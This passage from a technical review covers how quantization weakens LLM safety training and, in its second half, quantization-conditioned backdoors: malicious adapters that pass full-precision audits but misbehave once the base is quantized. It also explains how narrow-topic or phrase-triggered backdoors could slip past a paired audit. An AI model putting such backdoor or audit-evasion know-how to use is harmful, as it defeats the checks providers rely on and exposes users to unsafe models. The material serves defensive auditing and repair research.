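| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the random errors had almost no effect on these models. They would have pushed the models the same way as rounding did if the models simply reacted to any disturbance. Reversing the rounding error also reversed the direction of the estimated change, although neither reversal was significant on its own. Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the exact rounding error. This is supported by the change growing steadily as the error increased from half to twice its original size.

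This does not show that rounding is generally more dangerous than random change. Kaya ran the full set of comparisons only where the real 4-bit model had already shifted, and a model chosen for its large shift tends to stand out against six random ones. Some of the random errors also had large effects. Two of Llama's three shuffled versions complied 6.0 and 7.3 points less often, and one of the noise versions complied 6.5 points more. A 4-bit model may be just one of a wide range of possible outcomes, some safer than the original and some less safe.

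Half of Llama's rounding error was enough to cut compliance by 5.8 points, but it hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. A provider that relied on text prediction, a common quality check, would probably have missed the change in compliance.

### Uneven losses across tests

Quantization can damage one part of a model's safety and spare another. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a 16-bit Qwen3 4B with an 8-bit version, an AWQ version and a version made with a simpler 4-bit method. An LLM judge scored 300 answers per test.

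| Share of answers that… | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| satisfy ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| comply with harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| comply with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |

The simple 4-bit model followed explicit instructions about as well as the original but helped with deception 11 points more often. AWQ lost more of the original's ability to follow instructions but refused harmful requests slightly more often. A provider that tested only instruction following or only safety could easily choose the wrong format.

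Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization impairs subtle judgments most, since the deception requests are often morally ambiguous and the harmful ones are mostly blatant. They did not vary subtlety separately, so this is a guess. The rise in harmful compliance, from 14.7% to 19.0%, is only 13 more answers and could be chance.

The smaller Qwen3 1.7B shows how a general breakdown can look like a loss of safety. The simple 4-bit method raised its measured compliance with harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of its answers to those requests were largely repetition, compared with 3% at 16 bits, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. At least some of the answers counted as compliant were probably nonsense that didn't include a refusal.

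### Why the studies disagree

Two of these studies tested Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ and GPTQ and got very different results. Kadadekar found that both formats cut refusals by more than 20 points. Kaya found that the AWQ version complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original and that the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts, software and scoring, each of which can affect the results.

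Quantizing to very low precision usually weakens safety training more. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama 2 7B Chat with AWQ and measured attack success rates of 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 and 38.6% at 2. This fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that serious losses begin around 3 bits. The format can also affect the result at a given precision. Kaya compared two versions of Qwen 2.5 3B that both used 5 bits per weight, counting the stored scales. Under a forced start, one complied 4.1 percentage points more often than the original, while the other, in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, showed no significant change.

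**Model size.** In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ lowered the refusal rate by 62 points in the 1-billion-weight Llama model, 23 points in the 3-billion-weight Llama, and 16 points in the 7-billion-weight Mistral. Larger models may tolerate quantization errors better, but three models from two families are too few to establish that. None of the 2026 results above come from a model with more than 7 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

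Many quantization methods use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the model's weights, and some also train the model on it. Chen and colleagues tried ten examples of ordinary conversation and ten openly harmful ones with three methods that include training. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat after 4-bit quantization. The rate was 0.3% before quantization.

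| Method | Ordinary examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 85.3% |

All the models still scored at least 6.4 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, close to the original's 6.65. These results partly reflect fine-tuning. With QLoRA and ordinary examples, the 8-bit version was almost as unsafe as the 4-bit one, at 41.7%, so most of the damage probably came from the training rather than the rounding.

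Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and it can change safety more than quantization does. Chen and colleagues compare a 42.4% attack success rate for 4-bit AWQ with 0.3% for the original Llama 2, but they measured the AWQ figure under altered sampling settings. Under those settings, the full-precision model scored between 18% and 30%, and AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 points.

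Abbas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal in which 4-bit quantization had little effect on most models and temperature had larger effects. The effect of temperature depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a higher temperature always raised the average harm score of fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on fine-tuned Mistral models.

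Abbas and colleagues first counted refusals with a common type of phrase search. In a sample chosen to include known failures, it found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified, partly because one family of models wrote curly apostrophes, which the search did not recognise. After they fixed the apostrophe problem, the search showed that 4-bit quantization cut refusals by 4.7 points on average. When they corrected the figures using human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. The correction assumes that scoring errors are equally common before and after quantization. If the error rates differed by 2.6 points, that could account for the whole rise in harmful answers.

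Multiple-choice tests have similar problems. Quantizing SmolLM2 1.7B to 4 bits changed its accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a false one by anywhere from −13.6 to +9.8 points on the same questions, depending on the scoring rule.

Another cause matters particularly in multi-tenant services. LLM.int8() rounds a model's activations as well as its weights, which makes each answer depend on the other requests in its batch. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of 520 harmful requests, only 4% of SmolLM2 1.7B's 8-bit answers stayed the same, compared with 92% at 16 bits. The refusal label changed on 35 requests, although the overall refusal rate hardly changed. In a shared service, the batch includes other customers' requests, so a model could refuse a request during the provider's test and answer it later. NF4, which rounds only the weights, did not have this problem.

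Most of these tests are also in English. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found that quantization damaged safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English.

### Two ways to preserve refusals

Ordinary quantization methods try to keep the model's outputs close to the original's, and give no special weight to refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change that goal. Their method, contrastive alignment quantization, uses both the aligned model and the pre-trained model it came from. In simplified form, it minimises

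L = KL(*p*_aligned ‖ *p*_Q) − α · KL(*p*_base ‖ *p*_Q),

where each *p* is a model's next-token probabilities and Q marks the quantized model. The loss falls as the quantized model's probabilities get closer to the aligned model's and further from the pre-trained one's. The factor α, set to 0.75, controls how strong the push away is.

Pushing away from the pre-trained model on every token would also damage ordinary language, since the two reference models mostly agree. The method therefore calculates the second term only on the 500 tokens where their probabilities differ most. Without this restriction, the model's ability to predict text collapsed when α reached 1. The method calculates the first term only on the aligned model's 500 most likely tokens.

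The method leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts a matrix T that transforms them before rounding. For an input X,

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X),

so T makes no difference at full precision but changes which errors the rounding makes. This fits well with Kaya's finding. If the exact errors determine what happens to refusals, it should help to choose better errors of a similar size.

Wee and colleagues tested a demanding format that stores both the weights and the signals between layers in 4 bits. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, with OSTQuant as the strongest ordinary method.

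| Model | Full precision | OSTQuant | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The new method recovered about half the loss in Llama 3.1 and very little in Qwen2. For Llama 2 7B, it took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. Small gains may be noise, because the Llama 3.1 score rose and fell by 1 or 2 points as the researchers varied α and the number of tokens. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, but a model that can do so may still comply with a harmful request. The researchers tested refusals directly only on Qwen2, where their method also did best.

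Q-resafe, the method by Chen and colleagues, instead repairs a model after quantization. It gives the same prompts to the full-precision and quantized models, and trains the quantized one to prefer the full-precision model's answers. To protect the model's other abilities, it changes only the weights that score highest for importance to safety, which by default are the top 60%.

After repair with ordinary conversation data, 4-bit Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 1.8%, and even the 2-bit version had only 12.4%. Training all the weights on the same kind of preferences worked about as well, so the main benefit of Q-resafe's weight selection was speed. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours, while full preference training took 3.8 to 9.6. When the data contained 100 harmful examples, the repaired model's attack success rate was still 13.6 points above the original model's, while ordinary methods raised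 it by up to 92.3 points.

### What is known about customers' models

Kadadekar, Kaya, Abbas and colleagues, Agnihotri and colleagues, and Wee and colleagues all tested models as their developers had released them, not models that a customer had then fine-tuned. The "fine-tuned" model in Wee and colleagues' paper is the developer's own chat version. The calibration tests by Chen and colleagues come closer, because ten harmful examples during quantization work much like a customer's harmful training file.

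More direct evidence comes from the GPTQ and int8 copies in the one-bit experiment and from Tan and colleagues, who quantized Llama 2 after fine-tuning it on ordinary and partly harmful data. Both studies focused on whether compression can undo damage from fine-tuning. They are less informative about an honest customer's model that still refuses harmful requests at full precision but loses some of those refusals in a 4-bit copy.

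Kaya cites a finding by Razan and Shivam that quantization tends to break the refusals a model held most weakly at full precision. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without removing them, so quantizing a fine-tuned model might remove them even when nobody is attacking. A provider could check by running the same safety test on a customised model before and after quantization, with the software and format it uses for customers.

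The two repairs would also need a change before a provider could use them on customers' models. Both use the model before quantization as the reference, so if fine-tuning on a customer's data has already removed that model's refusals, the repairs would preserve the damage. The provider would have to use the original aligned model as the reference for safe answers, and then check that the customised model could still do the customer's task.

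## Adapters that pass a full-precision audit and fail once quantized

Rounding can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and an attacker can also exploit it on purpose. A model with a quantization-conditioned backdoor behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once it is quantized. The rounding itself is the trigger, so users don't need to type one. Researchers first demonstrated this in image classifiers, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate it in language models. The attack works against any company that tests the trained weights only before quantizing them.

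### Why a full-precision test cannot certify the quantized copy

Rounding can turn different weights into the same value. With a step of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Suppose a model refuses a certain request only when this one weight is above 0.32. At full precision, the version with 0.34 refuses and the version with 0.26 complies. After rounding, both comply. A full-precision test of the version with 0.34 would correctly report a refusal, but users would get the rounded model, which complies.

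Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, turn this into a definition. For a model M and a fixed rounding method Q, the equivalence class of M is the set of all full-precision models that round to the same result:

E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)}.

Each weight can move within an interval without changing its rounded value. In the example, the interval for 0.3 runs from 0.25 to 0.35. If the step stays fixed, the class contains every combination of weights from these intervals.

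Dardini and colleagues then prove that two models in the same class can behave differently:

1. In practical formats, at least one weight has an interval wider than zero.
2. Pick an input, and pick a weight that has room to move and affects the model's raw output scores on that input.
3. Keep all the other weights fixed and move this one within its interval. The scores change continuously, so two positions must give different scores.
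4. Both positions round to the same value. The two models therefore have the same quantized copy, although they differed before rounding.

The small change from quantization can also switch the model's answer if two possible answers were almost tied. Since the two models give different answers but share one quantized copy, at least one of them must answer differently from that copy.

The proof shows only that the full-precision model and its quantized copy differ on at least one input, and the difference could be too small to notice. Experiments are needed to show whether a model that looks safe can have a harmful quantized copy.

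A multi-tenant service may quantize only the base model W and leave each tenant's adapter Δ in full precision. The provider then tests W + Δ but serves Q(W) + Δ, where Q(W) is the quantized base. These two models differ by the base model's rounding error, Q(W) − W, which is the same for every tenant. That error usually has little effect on a model with a benign adapter, but it can have a large effect on one with a malicious adapter.

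### How large the gap can be

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a useful-looking adapter for a public base model. The attacker cannot alter the base model and does not know exactly how the victim will quantize it. One adapter in the study moderates content for Llama 3.1 8B by labelling each request safe or unsafe, and another program blocks the requests labelled unsafe. The attack targets requests about one restricted category, such as controlled substances.

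| Wrong "safe" verdicts on target requests | Full precision | 4-bit base (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adapter | 7.33% | 7.67% |
| Malicious adapter | 7.33% | 70.67% |

The full-precision results do not reveal the attack. On ordinary moderation requests, the malicious adapter scored slightly higher than the honest one. The two adapters were almost the same size, so a weight detector that relies on size would probably fail to tell them apart.

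The other two tasks gave similar results. A financial adapter mislabelled negative news as neutral in 1.33% of target cases at full precision and in 99.67% with the NF4 base. An adapter that chooses which software function to call never made the attacker's choice at full precision, but did so in 96.8% of target cases with the NF4 base.

The effect varies with the quantization format. The moderation adapter's rate of wrong "safe" verdicts was 94% with AWQ, 48% with GPTQ and only 12% with int8, where the honest adapter's rate was 7%. When Li and colleagues changed only the calibration data for GPTQ, the rate was 53%, 27% and 25% in three further versions. The label "4-bit GPTQ" therefore doesn't fully identify the model a provider tested.

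It also matters whether the provider merges the adapter into the base before rounding. The table shows average attack success over five 4-bit methods.

| Task | Only the base rounded, Q(W)+Δ | Both rounded separately, Q(W)+Q(Δ) | Merged, then rounded, Q(W+Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 75.3% | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Finance | 98.5% | 98.3% | 42.7% |
| Function calls | 94.4% | 94.2% | 62.6% |

Merging weakens the attack on average but does not reliably prevent it. With AWQ, merging cut the moderation rate from 94% to 19%. With simple rounding to the nearest value, the function-calling attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time after merging.

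The success of attacks on whole models also depends on the quantization format. Dardini and colleagues tested translation models that never swapped friendly and hostile forces at full precision, but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization. An attack on one model, designed for int8, succeeded 84% of the time with int8, 46% with NF4 and 5% with two other 4-bit formats.

Those figures are rough. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, on synthetic text, with models of about 1 billion weights. Another of their experiments gave 56% instead of 84% for the same model at int8.

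A complex quantization format does not in itself prevent the attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that it works on nine GGUF formats. The gap between the full-precision and quantized models reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code generation.

### The paired audit

Checking where a file came from does not establish that it is safe. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could rebuild popular quantized files exactly from their sources. They point out that even a perfect rebuild gives no protection when the source weights are malicious, because it shows only that those weights were quantized faithfully. A digital signature has the same limit, since it proves who published a file and not how the model behaves.

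Ordinary backdoor detectors may also miss these adapters. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detectors on image classifiers quantized to 8 bits. None caught a backdoor, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

The provider therefore has to test the behaviour of the quantized model. Li and colleagues propose a paired audit, which works as follows:

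1. The provider collects test inputs, records the acceptable answers to each, and groups the inputs by their correct answer.
2. It runs every input through the adapter twice, once on the full-precision base and once on the exact quantized base it plans to serve. The prompts are identical, and the model always picks its most likely token.
3. It reduces each answer to a decision, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and counts an unreadable answer as wrong.
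4. In each group, it counts the inputs that the adapter got right at full precision and wrong after quantization.
5. It rejects the adapter if the share of these new errors exceeds a set tolerance in any group.
6. It repeats the audit whenever the serving configuration changes.

For each group, the provider calculates

*H* = (right at full precision and wrong after quantization) / (all inputs in the group).

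Suppose a group has 60 unsafe requests and the tolerance is 12.5%. Eight new errors give *H* = 13.3%, so the provider rejects the adapter. If quantization also corrected eight old errors, overall accuracy would not change, but the provider would still reject the adapter because corrections do not offset new errors in *H*.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on all 15 combinations of three tasks and five 4-bit methods, using 60 inputs per group. They repeated each test with 100 different batches of inputs. The audit rejected the malicious adapter every time in 14 combinations and 99% of the time in the other. It never rejected the honest adapter in 13 combinations, and rejected it 4% and 1% of the time in the remaining two.

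These rates describe only a few adapters. Each task had one malicious adapter and one honest one, and the 100 repetitions changed only the test inputs. A provider with thousands of tenants would need to know how often the audit rejects honest adapters in general, which this experiment does not measure.

The tolerance is also hard to choose. Li and colleagues used 12.5% for moderation but 50% for the other two tasks, so an adapter could newly fail on half the inputs in a group and still pass. A much lower tolerance might reject honest adapters. AWQ lowered the honest financial adapter's score on ordinary inputs from 95.6 to 78.7 without any attack, a drop its owner would presumably want to know about. The tolerance also has to allow for noise, because even 8-bit rounding changed some of the judge's labels in Kaya's tests.

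An attack on a narrow topic could stay below the limit. If only 6 of the 60 unsafe requests concern the attacker's topic and quantization turns 4 of them into errors, *H* is 6.7% and the adapter passes. Smaller groups would help, but the provider has to guess which topics need their own group. A backdoor that requires both quantization and a secret phrase would pass because, as with other triggered backdoors, ordinary tests don't include the phrase.

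The new-error rule also misses adapters that are already bad at full precision. For comparison, Li and colleagues built an ordinary backdoor that gave wrong "safe" verdicts on 94% of target requests at both precisions. Quantization added almost no new errors, so the rule alone would have accepted it. The provider should also set a limit on total errors in the quantized model. According to Dardini and colleagues, testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the attack in all their experiments. The full-precision run is mainly useful for telling whether an error comes from the adapter or from rounding.

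A provider can also try to repair an adapter that fails. The table shows average attack success over the five 4-bit methods.

| Repair | Moderation | Finance | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Remove the smallest 30% of adapter entries | 67.7% | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Halve the adapter's strength | 10.3% | 29.7% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tune on the quantized base | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

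Fine-tuning on up to 256 trusted examples per task worked best. It lowered ordinary task scores by at most 1.5 points, but the provider has to repeat it for each configuration. Halving the adapter requires no data and worked well for moderation and function calls. In finance, however, it cut the ordinary score from 87.5 to 65.7, and the attack still worked in 30% of cases.

### Repairing the quantized model with ReQOR

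Those repairs change the adapter, whereas *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) corrects the quantized model. It works without knowing whether anyone attacked the model or what the attack does. The provider needs the full-precision weights, the quantized copy and a few ordinary prompts (50 in the paper's tests). The method assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, so that bringing the copy closer to it makes the copy safer.

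ReQOR treats each weight matrix separately. If the provider ran the two models side by side and compared their internal states, the difference at a late layer would include errors from all the earlier layers. Seo and colleagues avoid this by taking an input *x* that reaches the matrix while the quantized model is running, and passing the same *x* through both versions of the matrix. The difference is the error that this matrix adds:

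*c*(*x*) = (W − Q(W))*x*.

They collect these errors while the quantized model writes up to 16 tokens for each prompt. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in which the errors are largest. If the columns of U are the *r* strongest directions, the repaired output is

Q(W)*x* + UUᵀ(W − Q(W))*x*.

The factor UUᵀ keeps only the part of the correction that lies in the chosen directions. If the error were (0.5, 0.1) and U contained only the first direction, the repair would add 0.5 to the first number and leave the second uncorrected.

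The correction needs no training and has the same form as a LoRA adapter, with U as one thin matrix and Uᵀ(W − Q(W)) as the other. A rank-32 correction for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 262,144 numbers.

Seo and colleagues tested the repair on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, using three attack methods and three formats. The attacks made the quantized models insert a brand name, refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. With all the error directions restored, attack success averaged less than 4% in most settings. One attack had made quantized versions of Llama 3.2 3B refuse 95.1% of harmless requests, and the repair cut this to zero. The worst result was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the same kind of attack still succeeded 11.3% of the time, down from 39.6%. The repaired models scored 0.9 to 3.2 points higher on the MMLU exam than the unrepaired models.

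Restoring every direction raised average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which undoes much of the saving from quantization. The rank-32 version used 2.90 GiB and was nearly as effective in most settings.

Random noise in the weights and an earlier defence called QuantGuard did about as well as ReQOR in most of these tests. The difference was much clearer against a newer attack that works on another principle:

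| Defence | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4 |
| Random noise | 58.7% | 62.0 |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3 |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3 |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 6.9% | 63.6 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.3% | 64.0 |

QVec comes from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. It shifts the full-precision weights away from the rounding error and then rounds again:

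W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W).

The comparison may be unfair to QVec, because Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 throughout, while QVec's designers tune it for each model. The designers also exclude several cases, including backdoors that already work at full precision and models fine-tuned heavily after quantization.

The choice of directions to restore matters. In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions cut attack success to zero. In one case, restoring 32 random directions lowered it only from 89% to 85%. Ponkshe and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing supposed safety directions from a fine-tuning update worked no better than removing random ones. ReQOR can compare the quantized model directly with one that behaves well, so it does not have to find out where safety is stored.

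Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two existing methods for improving the quality of quantized models produce exactly the same correction as ReQOR. The source of the inputs *x* made a large difference. In one test, ReQOR and one of the older methods both left an attack success rate of 6.7% when the inputs came from the full-precision model, and 0% when they came from text that the quantized model had written. A provider that already uses one of the older methods may only need to change the inputs it collects.

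Like the two repairs in the previous section, ReQOR preserves any damage already present at full precision, including an ordinary backdoor. An attacker who knows about ReQOR might try to keep the harmful errors small on ordinary prompts. Seo and colleagues did not test such an attack.

They also tested whole models and not separate adapters, although the method might suit a multi-tenant service. When both versions receive the same input, the adapter's contribution cancels out:

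(W + Δ)*x* − (Q(W) + Δ)*x* = (W − Q(W))*x*.

Only the rounding error of the shared base remains, so one correction might work for every tenant. The strongest directions could still differ between tenants, because each adapter changes the inputs to later layers.

### Services that train adapters from customers' data

In all these language-model experiments, the attacker supplies finished weights. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the adapter freely, and Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls training. Services that accept finished adapters from customers are therefore directly exposed, as are companies that download them from public sites.

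A customer who can only upload examples has much less power, because the provider runs the training and the customer can neither edit the weights nor change the training objective. If the provider also keeps its base weights private, the customer cannot calculate the rounding error from quantizing them. None of the language-model studies shows that an attacker could use an ordinary fine-tuning job to produce an adapter that passes a full-precision audit and fails once quantized.

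A provider should not assume that controlling the training procedure rules out attacks that activate on quantization. In *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024) planted a quantization-activated backdoor in image classifiers using only poisoned training data, with no knowledge of the target model. However, image classifiers are much smaller and simpler than language models, and the attack also relied on a trigger in the image.

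The risk of accidental damage is already a reason to run the safety test on the copy users will receive. A provider that trains an adapter on a quantized base, as in QLoRA, and serves it on that same base can test the served model as soon as training ends. Moving the adapter to a different base format later would require another test.

A paired audit with 60 requests in each of 13 harm categories needs 1,560 answers per adapter, half of them from the quantized model. If the provider changes the shared base's quantization format, it can reuse the full-precision answers but needs 780 new quantized ones per adapter, or 7.8 million for 10,000 adapters. It could avoid much of this work by rarely changing the format.
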